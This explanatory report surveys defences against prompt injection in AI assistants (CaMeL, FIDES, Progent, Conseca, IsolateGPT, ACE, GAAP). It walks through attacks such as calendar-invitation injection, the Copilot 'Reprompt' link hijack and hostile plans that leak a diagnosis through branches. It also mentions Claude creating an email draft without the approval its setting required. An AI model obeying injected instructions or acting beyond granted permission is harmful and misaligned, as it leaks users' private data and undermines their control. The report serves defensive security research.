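With CaMeL, the assistant makes only tool calls that appear in the planner's program, and each call runs only if the policies allow it, given the labels on its arguments.

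The first promise alone would have blocked the attack on Gemini through a calendar invitation. A program written to answer a question about the user's schedule would contain no code for creating events, so the instruction in the invitation could not have made it create one. The quarantined model might still have misreported the day's meetings to the user, but it could not have published them.

The second promise is harder to state exactly, because a useful assistant discloses some private data on purpose. Security researchers often use a standard called noninterference, which requires that nothing an outsider observes depends on private data. An assistant that tells colleagues when its user is free fails this standard, because its answer depends on the user's private calendar.

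Dongol instead proposes comparing the real assistant with a reference assistant that runs the same program under the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real assistant is secure if an injection reveals only what the attacker could also have learned from the reference assistant. For example, if the user has authorised the assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar isn't a leak, because an ordinary meeting request would have obtained it too. If the injection also obtains a password reset code, that is a leak, because the reference assistant never sends one.

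By this standard, labels like CaMeL's stop the corrupted-answer leak in the program that Dongol studied. Labels that ignore control flow are not enough for every program, because which branch a program takes can also reveal private data. The standard also does not require the program to be wise, so if the planner writes one that sends too much data to too many people, an attacker can collect the surplus without breaking the guarantee.

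These promises depend on several assumptions.

The planner reads the user's request directly, so the request must be trustworthy, as the usual threat model assumes. If the request includes pasted text or a forwarded email, an instruction in that text could shape the program.

The policies must be correct, and the CaMeL paper concedes that users would have to specify and maintain them. AgentDojo's four simulated settings alone have 28 security policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that anything requiring end users to think about policies makes him deeply nervous. He hopes for well-chosen defaults and a clear interface.

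CaMeL also applies its policies to one tool call at a time, which makes rules about a whole task difficult to express. Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven unsafe programs for a security team's assistant, including one that took a drastic step before anyone had approved it. A simplified version of CaMeL caught only the program that passed a tainted value to a tool. The researchers deliberately chose the other six to break rules that CaMeL can't express, so the test shows that such gaps exist but not how often they would matter.

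The interpreter must attach and carry the labels correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing the restricted Python with a language designed for security. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues, more fundamentally, that CaMeL's tracking misses information revealed by a branch the program doesn't take, so CaMeL offers no sound guarantee for arbitrary programs.

CaMeL's main advantage over a hardened model is that it does not rely on the quarantined model behaving well. It also relies relatively little on the planner. If the planner mistakenly writes a program that does the wrong thing, the interpreter still applies the policies to that program. This could catch some accidents like those Meta employees reported with Muse, such as sending one person's messages to another.

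This design also benefits privacy because the company that runs the planner needs to receive only the user's request, not the user's emails or files. The quarantined model does a simpler task, so it can be smaller, and Willison notes that it could run on the user's own device.

### What lies outside the guarantee

CaMeL is not designed to prevent attacks that only produce misleading text. If planted text makes the quarantined model report that a bill is due tomorrow when it isn't, the user may pay early or pay the wrong person, even though no tool call broke a rule. Hardening the quarantined model still helps here because it makes the model less likely to repeat false claims.

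The design also has trouble with tasks whose steps are in the untrusted content. A planner that can't read the letter from school can't write a program that carries out the letter's requests. Foerster and colleagues regard such tasks as a fundamental limitation of the approach. The planner can partly get around this by writing a program with conditions, such as one that adds an event to the calendar if the quarantined model decides that an email is a meeting request. But an attacker who controls the quarantined model's answer can then choose which branch runs, though not add a new one. The version for graphical interfaces has the same weakness, and Foerster and colleagues attacked it in this way.

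### The AgentDojo result

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded on AgentDojo when CaMeL ran on o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, took these figures from CaMeL's published results and did not reproduce them.

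*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports more cautiously that CaMeL eliminates nearly all AgentDojo attacks. Both accounts can be true if the remaining attacks fell outside CaMeL's threat model, as an attack that only produces misleading text would. In that case, "zero" refers only to the attacks that CaMeL is designed to stop.

Narisetty and colleagues also object that the result comes from a fixed set of attacks, the kind of test that made many of the defences broken by Nasr and colleagues look nearly perfect. The objection has less force against part of CaMeL's guarantee. Researchers who optimise an attack against a hardened model search for wording that the model will obey, but CaMeL's planner never reads the untrusted text, so no wording can add a tool call to the program. An attacker who knows CaMeL would do better to target what the fixed test doesn't cover, such as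 a gap in a policy, a value that the policies accept, or the user who approves exceptions.

The static result is still useful evidence that the implementation works as designed, at least when a single assistant uses well-defined tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines what happens when several such assistants exchange messages.

### Letting numbers and fixed choices through

The strict separation of the Dual LLM pattern rules out tasks in which the planner has to think about what the assistant has read. A shopping assistant that can't learn anything from product reviews will choose badly. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, relax the rule by letting the quarantined model send the planner certain types of value:

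- whole numbers
- decimal numbers
- true or false
- a choice from a list of options that the designer wrote in advance

Free text may not pass to the planner, but a date can if the designer provides a list of dates or time slots to choose from. The planner sees these values and can adapt its plan to them, whereas a CaMeL program can only use them in ways the planner planned for. This extends Willison's exception for fixed categories. The related map-reduce pattern appears in a collection of secure designs that Willison has summarised. For example, to find this month's invoices, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is relevant, so a malicious file can affect only the answer about itself.

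Typed outputs are meant to keep out injected instructions, since a rating of 7 can't contain one. The researchers also limit the length of lists, because a long enough series of numbers could encode text. A single number with no upper limit could in principle do the same, so a designer should restrict the range as well.

Jacob and colleagues built three assistants, each with and without the defence, and attacked both versions. The shopping assistant had to find the right product for each of 500 requests, despite a planted review meant to steer it away from that product. In the defended version, the quarantined model scored each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. The planner received only the median scores and the number of reviews.

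The scheduling assistant arranged meetings by email for 100 pairs of simulated people. The researchers put a marker phrase in every private calendar entry and counted an attack as successful if the phrase appeared in an email the assistant sent. In the defended version, the quarantined model read the other person's emails and passed on only a list of one-hour slots. A separate model, which never saw those emails, wrote the replies.

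The third assistant repaired software on the basis of bug reports, which anyone can file. The quarantined model passed on the type of bug and the file and line numbers where it probably lay. The researchers measured these results:

| Assistant | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
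| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug repair | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Each assistant was tested with only one attack wording, so the zero attack success rates add little to the argument from the design. The effect on completed tasks is more informative. The design did not reduce successes in scheduling, because a meeting time fits into a list of slots. It reduced successes in bug repair by about a third, because people explain bugs in prose, and a file name and line number omit most of that explanation.

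A value can have the right type and still be false. Planted text in a review can make the quarantined model return a score of 0, and the planner cannot tell that the score is false. Jacob and colleagues treat this as deception, which their method does not try to prevent. The damage is often no greater than if the same person had written a dishonest, scathing review. Taking the median score also helps, because one false score barely moves it, but an attacker who can post many reviews could still shift it.

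Typed outputs suit some tasks much better than others. They can give the planner a bill's amount and due date, such as £84 due on the 12th, or identify an email as a meeting request. They can't convey what a friend is upset about, or what a letter from school asks for unless the designer anticipated the request. Bob's address is also free text, but a designer could have the quarantined model pick from a numbered list of the user's contacts instead. A poisoned note could then cause the document to go to the wrong contact, but not to a stranger.

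Free text that bypasses the planner may also cause trouble later. In the scheduling assistant, the quarantined model writes a description of the meeting, and the software copies it into the user's calendar without showing it to the planner. This keeps the current task safe, but the description comes from a stranger's email, and the next assistant to read the calendar may not have the same protection.

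## Labelling data and checking each tool call: FIDES, Progent, Conseca and IsolateGPT

A calendar entry copied from a stranger's email would be less dangerous if it carried a label recording its origin. The next assistant could still read the entry, but a program outside the model could use the label to stop that assistant from sending email or moving money in response.

The research systems FIDES, Progent, Conseca and IsolateGPT let the assistant keep planning after it reads untrusted content, but use labels or rules outside the model to limit what it can do next. Like an ordinary assistant, it can choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, which helps with tasks like acting on the letter from school. CaMeL also checks labels, but its planner has to write a whole program before the system opens anything.

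### How FIDES combines labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft research system that attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is "untrusted" if an outsider may have influenced the data, and "trusted" otherwise. The confidentiality label can be as simple as "public" or "secret", but a list of permitted readers is more useful for an assistant that writes to many people.

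When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter version of each label. It is untrusted if either piece is untrusted, and its permitted readers are the people who appear on both lists:

readers(*x* and *y* combined) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose a user asks the assistant to compare a builder's emailed quote with her household budget and send the comparison to her partner.

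| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Budget file | Trusted | The user and her partner |
| Builder's email | Untrusted | The user and the builder |
| Comparison of the two | Untrusted | The user |

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies that use these labels. The integrity policy allows a tool call with real consequences, such as sending an email, only if nothing untrusted has influenced it. The confidentiality policy allows a tool call to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

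The confidentiality policy would stop the assistant from sending the comparison to the builder, who isn't allowed to see the budget, even if planted text in his email had hijacked the model. It would also stop the assistant from sending the comparison to the partner, even though the user asked it to, because the partner never received the builder's email.

The confidentiality policy alone doesn't prevent hijacking, but it limits what a hijacked assistant can give away. The integrity policy alone would let the assistant send data to people who are not on the data's list of readers, but only when no untrusted text has influenced the assistant, in which case the user presumably intended it.

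### Keeping the planner's context clean

FIDES can't trace which part of a model's input influenced which part of its output, so it gives the output the combined labels of everything the model has read. If the planner model reads the builder's email, FIDES treats all the planner's later decisions as untrusted, and the integrity policy blocks the message to the partner along with every other consequential action.

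To avoid this, FIDES checks each tool result before the planner model sees it. If a field would make the model's context less trusted or more secret, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Everything else stays visible, so the model might see when an email arrived but not the email's text. Willison's original Dual LLM design, by contrast, hides all fetched content.

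The budget task would then run as follows:

1. The planner model requests the budget and the builder's email. FIDES hides both in variables, because the budget is private and the email is untrusted.
2. The planner model has the quarantined model compare the two variables. FIDES stores the answer in a third variable with the combined labels.
3. The planner model asks to email the third variable to the partner. Its context still contains only the user's request and some variable names, so its choice of tool and recipient counts as trusted.

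An instruction planted in the builder's email could make the quarantined model write a misleading comparison, but it couldn't change the recipient. The email to the partner would now pass an integrity policy that covers only the choice of tool and recipient. The email would still fail a strict confidentiality policy, so somebody has to decide whether a trusted request may override the list of readers.

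*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of the Dual LLM pattern because of this division of labour. FIDES is more flexible because its planner model can read a variable's contents if necessary.

If the planner model opens the letter from school, its context becomes untrusted. It can still tell the parent what the letter says, but the integrity policy then blocks it from paying for the school trip.

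The planner model can reduce this drawback by asking the quarantined model for a restricted answer, much as in Jacob and colleagues' assistants. For example, to add a calendar event if any of three hidden emails contains a meeting request, it asks the quarantined model whether any of them does and opens only the yes-or-no answer. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no, which carries a single bit, while rejecting untrusted free text. The planner model then has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into another variable, and passes that variable to the calendar without opening it.

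### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with the AgentDojo attack that worked best against GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary assistant, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with the policies on. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three with the policies on, but the researchers examined such cases by hand and excluded calls that the policies had blocked and actions that the policies allowed.

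The ordinary assistant also had no successful injections once it had to obey the policies. The policies therefore account for the security, and hidden variables mainly let the assistant complete more tasks under them. Averaging the published results over AgentDojo's four settings, with no attack present, gives these figures:

| Model | Ordinary assistant, no policies | Ordinary assistant with policies | FIDES with policies |
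|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 42% | 50% |
| o1 | 84% | 44% | 61% |

Many of the remaining failures were intentional. Several banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks the payment once the planner model has read the file.

The tested policies were looser than the two basic ones. An email could go out if it satisfied either the confidentiality policy or a weaker integrity policy, which checked whether the decision to send it was trusted but ignored the labels on the recipient and the message. The attack on Bob's document would work under those rules, because the planner model could pass along the attacker's address without seeing it, and its context would stay trusted. FIDES can enforce a stricter rule that requires a trusted recipient, but the tests recorded zero successful injections without that rule.

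FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers data the assistant sends directly but not what an observer can infer from the assistant's choice of actions.

### Progent: rules on tool names and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules, without labelling data. A rule might allow a Slack message only if the recipient is the user's own account. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, it returns an explanation of the block to the assistant, which can try another way to finish the task.

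A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and the list of available tools, before the assistant has read anything untrusted. After a tool call, the same kind of model can propose changes to the rules. It first checks, without seeing the tool's result, whether the rules might need to change, and reads the result only if they might. Users, developers and organisations can also add permanent rules that the generated ones can't override.

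In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the policy-writing model proposes rules for reading email, looking up the user's Slack account and posting to Slack. Once the assistant has found the account, a further change allows posting only to that account. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the instruction fools the policy-writing model, the model proposes a rule that would allow the forwarding.

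Progent can't determine whether a proposal is honest, but it can determine whether the proposal gives the assistant more power. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the current rules allow and *A*(*P*′) is the set under the proposed rules, Progent automatically accepts the change when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, makes this comparison. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning the assistant's powers can only stay the same or shrink between approvals.

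The approver still has to tell a legitimate expansion from a malicious one. In the example, the to-do list and the planted instruction both arrive by email, and both can produce a request for more permissions. Such requests would be rare, though, since expansions made up only 6% of policy updates in the AgentDojo tests.

When GPT-4o both ran the assistant and wrote the rules, Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on utility. On another test suite, Agent Security Bench (ASB), the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

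In the AgentDojo test, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the solver's comparison did not affect the 1.0% figure. Most of the improvement came from the initial rules, which lowered the rate to 2.5% without any later changes. When a person with good security awareness reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

The researchers excluded two attacks that steer the user towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop an attacker who only influences a choice among permitted actions. They also tried three adaptive attacks of their own, including one that tells the policy-writing model to allow the attacker's tools. These raised the attack success rate only slightly.

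Progent's main weakness in protecting private data is that it doesn't track what a message contains. The Slack rule in the example fixes the recipient but allows any message text. If the user asks the assistant to answer a stranger's email, the rules have to allow a reply to that stranger, and Progent has no record of whether the reply includes data from the user's files.

### Conseca: rules written from trusted context only

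Progent's policy-writing model may read untrusted text when it updates the rules. Conseca, a Google prototype described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), avoids this. A language model writes the rules once for each task, from the user's request, the tools' documentation and context the developer has marked as trusted. The assistant can read any text while it works, but that text cannot change the rules.

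For example, a user called Alice asks the assistant to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. Conseca's model allows the assistant to send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her workplace and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting email. Each rule comes with a short reason in plain language, so a person can check it before the task starts or in a later audit.

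This design works poorly when the request depends on content the model can't read. If Alice asks the assistant to follow the instructions in her manager's latest email, the model has to write the rules without reading that email. The rules may then be strict enough to block the task or loose enough to allow an attack.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 tasks involving files and email. With Conseca, the assistant completed an average of 12.0 tasks, compared with 14.0 without any rules and 12.2 under a fixed rule that only banned deletion. They also planted an email asking the assistant to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the assistant to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. One planted email is too few to establish an attack success rate.

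Conseca also judges each action separately. It might allow an email to a colleague without noticing that the assistant has already sent a hundred.

### IsolateGPT and the hub between apps

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can use apps from other companies. If these apps share one context, text from one app can change how the assistant treats another. The model can also mix up their data even without an attacker, for example by giving a travel app something the user told a health app.

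*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) runs each app in its own environment with its own language model. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses an app and passes it the context it needs. Apps can exchange information only through the hub, in a defined format and with the user's permission. Wu and colleagues found that the system stopped the attacks they tried and completed the same tasks as one without isolation.

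*ACE*, a later paper by Li, Mallick and colleagues at the NDSS security symposium in 2026, reported three attacks on the hub in the public version of IsolateGPT. The hub uses language models to plan the task and decide what to do next, and these models read descriptions and results that the apps supply.

In the researchers' example, a user wants to compare fares from two ride apps, one of which is malicious. The malicious app's description led the planner to leave the other app out. Its results could also make the hub report an inflated fare for the other app, or abandon the task before consulting it. The attacks worked through the hub, so the apps remained in separate environments throughout.

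None of the three attacks stole private data. However, Li and colleagues note that IsolateGPT's privacy protection depends on the user's decisions and warn that frequent requests will wear users out.

Their alternative, ACE, plans the task from the user's request before the planning model receives information about which apps exist. The plan is a short program that uses placeholders such as "document reader" and "email sender". ACE then looks for a suitable app for each placeholder and considers each candidate separately, so one app's description can't cause ACE to reject another. Before running the program, ACE checks whether it would send data anywhere that the user's policy forbids.

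ACE stopped the three new attacks and all the attacks in two existing test suites, and it completed more than 80% of the tasks in a third suite. It is less flexible than IsolateGPT because, like CaMeL, it fixes the plan in advance. It also handles only single requests so far, while a personal assistant has to carry information from one request to the next.

### How the four systems compare

| System | What it checks | Who writes the rules | What must be trustworthy | Does it protect confidentiality? |
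|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Labels on the planner model's context and, under stricter policies, on the values in the call | Developers or organisations | The user's request, the labels and the policies | Yes, for data sent directly, if the reader lists are right and the policy enforces them |
| Progent | Tool names and arguments | A language model, with optional permanent rules from people | The user's request, the initial rules and whoever approves expansions | Partly: it can limit recipients but does not track private data |
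| Conseca | Tool names and arguments | A language model that sees only trusted context | The user's request, the context marked as trusted and the model's judgement | Partly, in the same way as Progent |
| IsolateGPT | Exchanges between apps | The designers set the format, and the user grants permission | The hub, the app descriptions and the user's decisions | Partly: it limits what each app receives, subject to the user's permission |

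FIDES is the only one of the four that can recognise private data after the assistant has copied or summarised it. Progent is easier to add to an existing assistant because it sits between the assistant and its tools and needs no labels. It also works alongside a hardened model. When the assistant ran on Claude Sonnet 4, Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5%.

### Wrong and missing labels

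A program that applies fixed rules does so consistently, even when a rule or label is wrong.

Most emails and files don't come with a list of permitted readers. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but they point out that people may have shared it more widely, in which case FIDES is too strict. A label that is too permissive can leak data. By default, FIDES treats the user's own request as public, so if the user types a passport number into the request, FIDES doesn't restrict who may receive it. The developer has to anticipate this and assign a stricter label.

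Integrity labels are just as hard to get right, though Costa and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty in their AgentDojo test. They marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also meant that the labels covered every place where an attack could appear, and a developer labelling a real inbox has no list of those places.

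In one banking task, for example, the user asked the assistant to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions but showed their amounts and dates as trusted data, and the assistant changed the password because one amount was large. This broke no policy, but anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so a stranger might be able to trigger the change in a real account.

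Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a detector finds no injection in it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on detectors suggest that the warning is justified.

Progent and Conseca avoid labelling every piece of data, but someone still has to decide what to trust. Conseca's prototype trusts the names of files and folders. The sender of an attachment usually chooses its name, so if the assistant saves the attachment under that name, a stranger's text can reach the model that writes the rules. Tsai and Bagdasarian recognise that even an email address could contain an instruction, and leave developers to decide which sources are safe.

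*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar objection to Progent. Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people find hard to write, and a planted instruction may cause an update that loosens those rules. The solver can detect the loosening, but this helps only if the approver refuses the update.

Progent's success on ASB depended on knowing which tools to trust. In most of its failures, the attacker's tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of useful tools, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without further information. When they used that information to write rules by hand, the attack success rate fell to zero.

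A company can pay someone to maintain this information, and Progent lets the company's rules override those of individual users. Households have no security staff, so the maker of a personal assistant would have to choose default labels and rules for millions of different inboxes, and users would have to notice and correct the ones that were wrong for them.

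## Treating the model itself as hostile: the GAAP execution environment

FIDES, Progent, Conseca and CaMeL all treat the user's request as genuine, so an attacker who could write the request would control the starting point of all four.

Stanley and colleagues built GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) to defend against that attacker. GAAP asks the user which outside parties may receive which private data, stores the answers, and blocks every disclosure the user hasn't allowed. It doesn't try to detect whether a request or the model is hostile.

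### A request the user did not write

Many AI services accept a prompt as part of a web link and run it when someone opens the link. *Reprompt*, from the data-security company Varonis, describes how researchers used this feature to take over sessions of Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The victim only had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot then ran the attacker's text as though the victim had typed it.

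That text connected Copilot to the attacker's server, which sent further instructions based on each answer. Copilot could reveal the user's name, their location and a summary of their last conversation, and the exchange continued after the victim closed the chat. Copilot's safeguard against such leaks covered only the first web request. Inspecting the opening prompt would not have revealed what the attacker wanted, because the later instructions came from the server.

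Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). The flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies. But in June, Varonis disclosed a similar attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, which has the same access to company data as the employee using it.

The usual threat model excludes this kind of attack. If the victim's assistant had used CaMeL, the planner would have received the attacker's text and written a program to carry it out. CaMeL's policies would still have applied and might have stopped the data at the last step. But the guarantee that no outsider can add a tool call would not have helped, because the attacker's text would have determined the whole program.

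A developer can fix this vulnerability by treating text from a link as untrusted, as Varonis recommends. Pasted text and forwarded emails are harder to handle because the user actually submitted them.

### Why the model should not grant permission

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that a model shouldn't decide what to disclose, but its argument doesn't depend on prompt injection. It considers an outsider who tries to get private information out of the assistant just by dealing with it. Existing defences often give the model privacy instructions, some of which include steps for verifying identities and obtaining consent. But the model must first recognise that somebody is asking for private data, and it has to judge this from messages the outsider writes. If it misreads them, it never starts the checks.

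Shim and colleagues therefore want to put the control in software outside the conversation that inspects every attempt to write or share data. Their system still uses a separate model to compare a proposed message with the protected records, whereas in GAAP no model takes part in the decision.

Commercial assistants are a long way from this. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five of them in May and June. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A draft does little harm, but the same inference would be dangerous if an attacker had supplied the prompt.

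The two researchers also surveyed 21 proposed systems in which users set their own permissions. GAAP was the only one whose designers treated the company providing the model as a possible adversary. This protection is useful even to someone who trusts the company, because most assistants send personal data to its servers. A user who runs GAAP on her own computer can decide item by item which data to send. If the company runs GAAP in its cloud, she has to trust it not to bypass the checks, and GAAP protects her only against injection and the model's mistakes.

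### The parts of GAAP

With GAAP, the model can't call tools itself. It receives the user's request, a description of the available tools and the names of the private data GAAP holds, and replies with a short program called the plan. GAAP runs the plan and checks each call. The tools connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking assistants to outside services, so GAAP can intercept all calls in one place.

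GAAP keeps items such as the user's date of birth and airline rewards number in a database, each under a name. The model sees the names but not the values. To check the user in for a flight, it writes a plan that refers to "date of birth", and GAAP fills in the actual date when the plan runs. If the plan needs an item that isn't in the database, GAAP asks the user for it and keeps the answer for next time.

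Without this database, a plan would have to search the user's email and files for the rewards number. The search might fail, or it might return a file full of other private data, which would give the result more taints than the task requires. GAAP offers an optional search by a separate, isolated model, but it works only if the user has given the model's provider access to all their files. The user confirms each value before GAAP stores it.

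The name of a data item can also reveal private information. If an item is called "insulin dose", the model's provider can infer a likely diagnosis even though the dose stays hidden. GAAP lets the user reject any new name in a plan.

A second database holds the user's permission rules. When GAAP has to ask the user whether an outside party may receive an item, it stores the answer and applies it to that item and party from then on. The user can also allow a disclosure once or withdraw a permission later.

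The permissions database starts out empty. Stanley and colleagues provide no defaults because people hold different data, deal with different companies and differ in what they are willing to share. The assistant's maker doesn't have to guess what users want, but users have to answer a lot of questions at first. Michael and Roesner found only three systems that relied on the user to decide whether an action was acceptable. GAAP and IsolateGPT save the user's answer as a lasting rule, while the third asks again with every request.

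Each tool comes with a short annotation file describing where it sends data, which GAAP needs in order to ask the user sensible questions about sharing. An email tool's annotation identifies the outside party by the recipient's address, so GAAP can ask about sharing one file with one address. Without the annotation, GAAP could only ask whether the user wants to share all their files with everyone the email service can reach.

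Annotations also list which data a service may send back later. A food-ordering service might repeat the dishes in its confirmation but should never repeat the customer's password, so its annotation includes the dishes and rules out the password. GAAP assumes that the service may return any item the annotation doesn't rule out.

GAAP trusts the annotations, so a mistake in one can cause a leak, for example if the annotation describes a calendar event as private when outsiders can read it. Stanley and colleagues expect an open-source community to write and check the annotations. A mistake about returned data matters most when an honest service sends back more than expected, since a dishonest service could pass the password on without the assistant's help.

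The fourth part, the disclosure log, records each private item that GAAP has released, the party that received it, the time, and the call that released it. The log persists across tasks and includes disclosures that the user allowed only once. The user can read it, and it also lets GAAP recognise private data that comes back from outside.

The model writes its plans in a small language, and GAAP's interpreter executes them and attaches the taints. In an earlier version of GAAP, the model wrote ordinary Python and an existing analysis tool traced the data through it. A small language makes tracking errors less likely because tracking requires a correct rule for every operation that can move data, and Python has many such operations.

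### Emailing information.txt to Alice

Stanley and colleagues use the example of a user who asks the assistant to email a file called information.txt to Alice. A simplified plan might look like this:

```
address  = private_data("alice_email")
contents = read_file("information.txt")
send_email(to=address, body=contents)
```

The model has seen neither Alice's address nor the file. GAAP attaches taints as it runs each line:

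| Line | Taints on the result or call | What GAAP does |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the address | "alice_email" | Fetches the address without a question, because nothing has left |
| Read the file | "information.txt", and any private items that GAAP has previously written to the file | Reads the file without a question, for the same reason |
| Send the email | All the taints from the first two lines | Checks every item against the recipient and asks the user about any that no permission covers |

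If this is the first time, GAAP asks the user whether Alice's address may receive the contents of information.txt. Alice's address is also private data, so GAAP has to check that too, and it can ask both questions in one prompt. If an earlier task saved the user's Social Security number in the file, GAAP also asks whether Alice may have the number. When the user agrees, GAAP sends the email and adds the disclosures to the log.

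An attacker who controls the model can write a different plan. If the plan sends the file to the attacker's address, the question shows that address. If the plan looks up the Social Security number and presents it in the email as a phone number, the question still mentions the Social Security number, because the taint comes from the database entry regardless of how the plan labels or disguises the number.

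GAAP can't tell whether the address belongs to Alice, though. If someone has put a false address in the user's contacts, the user has to notice it when the question appears, as with Bob's address in CaMeL.

### Branches and refused calls

A tool call can reveal a private fact without containing it. One attack in Stanley and colleagues' test makes the assistant use one tool if the user has diabetes and another if not. Neither call includes medical information, but an outsider who can see which tool the assistant used learns whether the user has diabetes. A program that checks only the contents of the calls misses this leak.

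GAAP therefore gives everything inside a branch the taint of the data that decided the branch. Suppose a plan orders a sugar-free dessert if the user has diabetes and a chocolate cake otherwise. Both orders carry the taint "has diabetes", so GAAP asks the user whether the restaurant may receive that information. The question is accurate, even if it seems odd to the user, because a restaurant that knew the plan could work out the diagnosis from the order.

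Values set inside a branch need the same treatment. If the branch only writes "sugar-free" or "chocolate" into a variable and the plan places the order later, the variable has to stay tainted after the branch ends. Otherwise the order would appear to contain nothing private.

The same reasoning applies to answers from the quarantined model, which GAAP treats as another outside party. The user has to permit sharing a file with it, and its answer carries the taints of everything it read, even if the answer is only yes or no. For example, a plan might use the quarantined model to check whether a report is complete and notify a colleague only if it is. The notification then carries the report's taint, even though it doesn't quote the report.

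A refused call creates a less obvious leak. When the user says no, GAAP returns an error to the plan, which can then do something else, such as report the problem. But the error also carries information. For example, a user might let a clinic know about their diabetes but not their passport number. A hostile plan could try to send the clinic the passport number if the user has diabetes and a blank if not. The first call fails and the second succeeds, so the plan could reveal the diagnosis to a stranger by sending them a harmless-looking greeting only when it gets an error.

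The error has to carry the taints of the call that GAAP blocked. The greeting then inherits those taints through the branch, so GAAP asks the user before it contacts the stranger. If the error carried no taint, GAAP would find nothing private in the greeting, and the stranger would learn the diagnosis from the greeting's arrival.

### When the plan has to change

To handle tasks like the letter from school, which don't suit CaMeL's fixed plan, GAAP lets the model see some results and write another plan. In one of Stanley and colleagues' test tasks, the user asks the assistant to follow the instructions in a text file, which say to get a restaurant's menu and order a coffee. GAAP handles the task in stages:

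1. The first plan reads the file and asks to pass its contents to the model.
2. GAAP treats the model as an outside party, so it asks the user for permission and logs the disclosure.
3. The model reads the instructions and writes a second plan, which orders the coffee.
4. GAAP puts the file's taint on every call in the second plan.

The last step is necessary because GAAP, like FIDES, can't trace which parts of the file influenced what the model wrote next.

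The taint can cover much more data than is actually disclosed. The restaurant may receive only an order for one coffee, but GAAP prompts the user for permission to share the contents of the file with it. The user might sensibly refuse such a broad request, in which case the order fails, or agree and give the assistant more freedom than the task needs. Each further plan adds the taints of whatever the model has newly read, so the list of items tends to grow over a long task.

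GAAP could use the same procedure for the letter from school if the parent lets the model's provider read it and lets the payment service receive whatever data the payment discloses. Unlike FIDES, GAAP has no rule against acting on untrusted text, so it does more of what the parent wants. But it would also pay an impostor named in a forged letter if the permissions covered the data involved.

### Data that comes back from the airline

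In the flight check-in, GAAP asks the user at the start whether the airline may receive her date of birth, rewards number and other details. For her next flight with the same airline, it asks only about new items, such as the confirmation number.

Suppose she later asks the assistant to fetch the check-in confirmation from the airline and email it to a friend. The confirmation may repeat details from her private database, such as her passport number, but it arrives as new, unmarked text from an outside service. Ordinary taint tracking within a single task would not link those details to the database.

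GAAP first taints the confirmation as data returned by the airline. Before the email goes out, GAAP searches the disclosure log for every private item that the airline has received, even if the check-in was days or months ago. It excludes any items that this call can't return according to its annotations, then checks whether the friend may receive each of the rest. If the passport number is among them and the user has never allowed the friend to have it, GAAP asks the user for permission.

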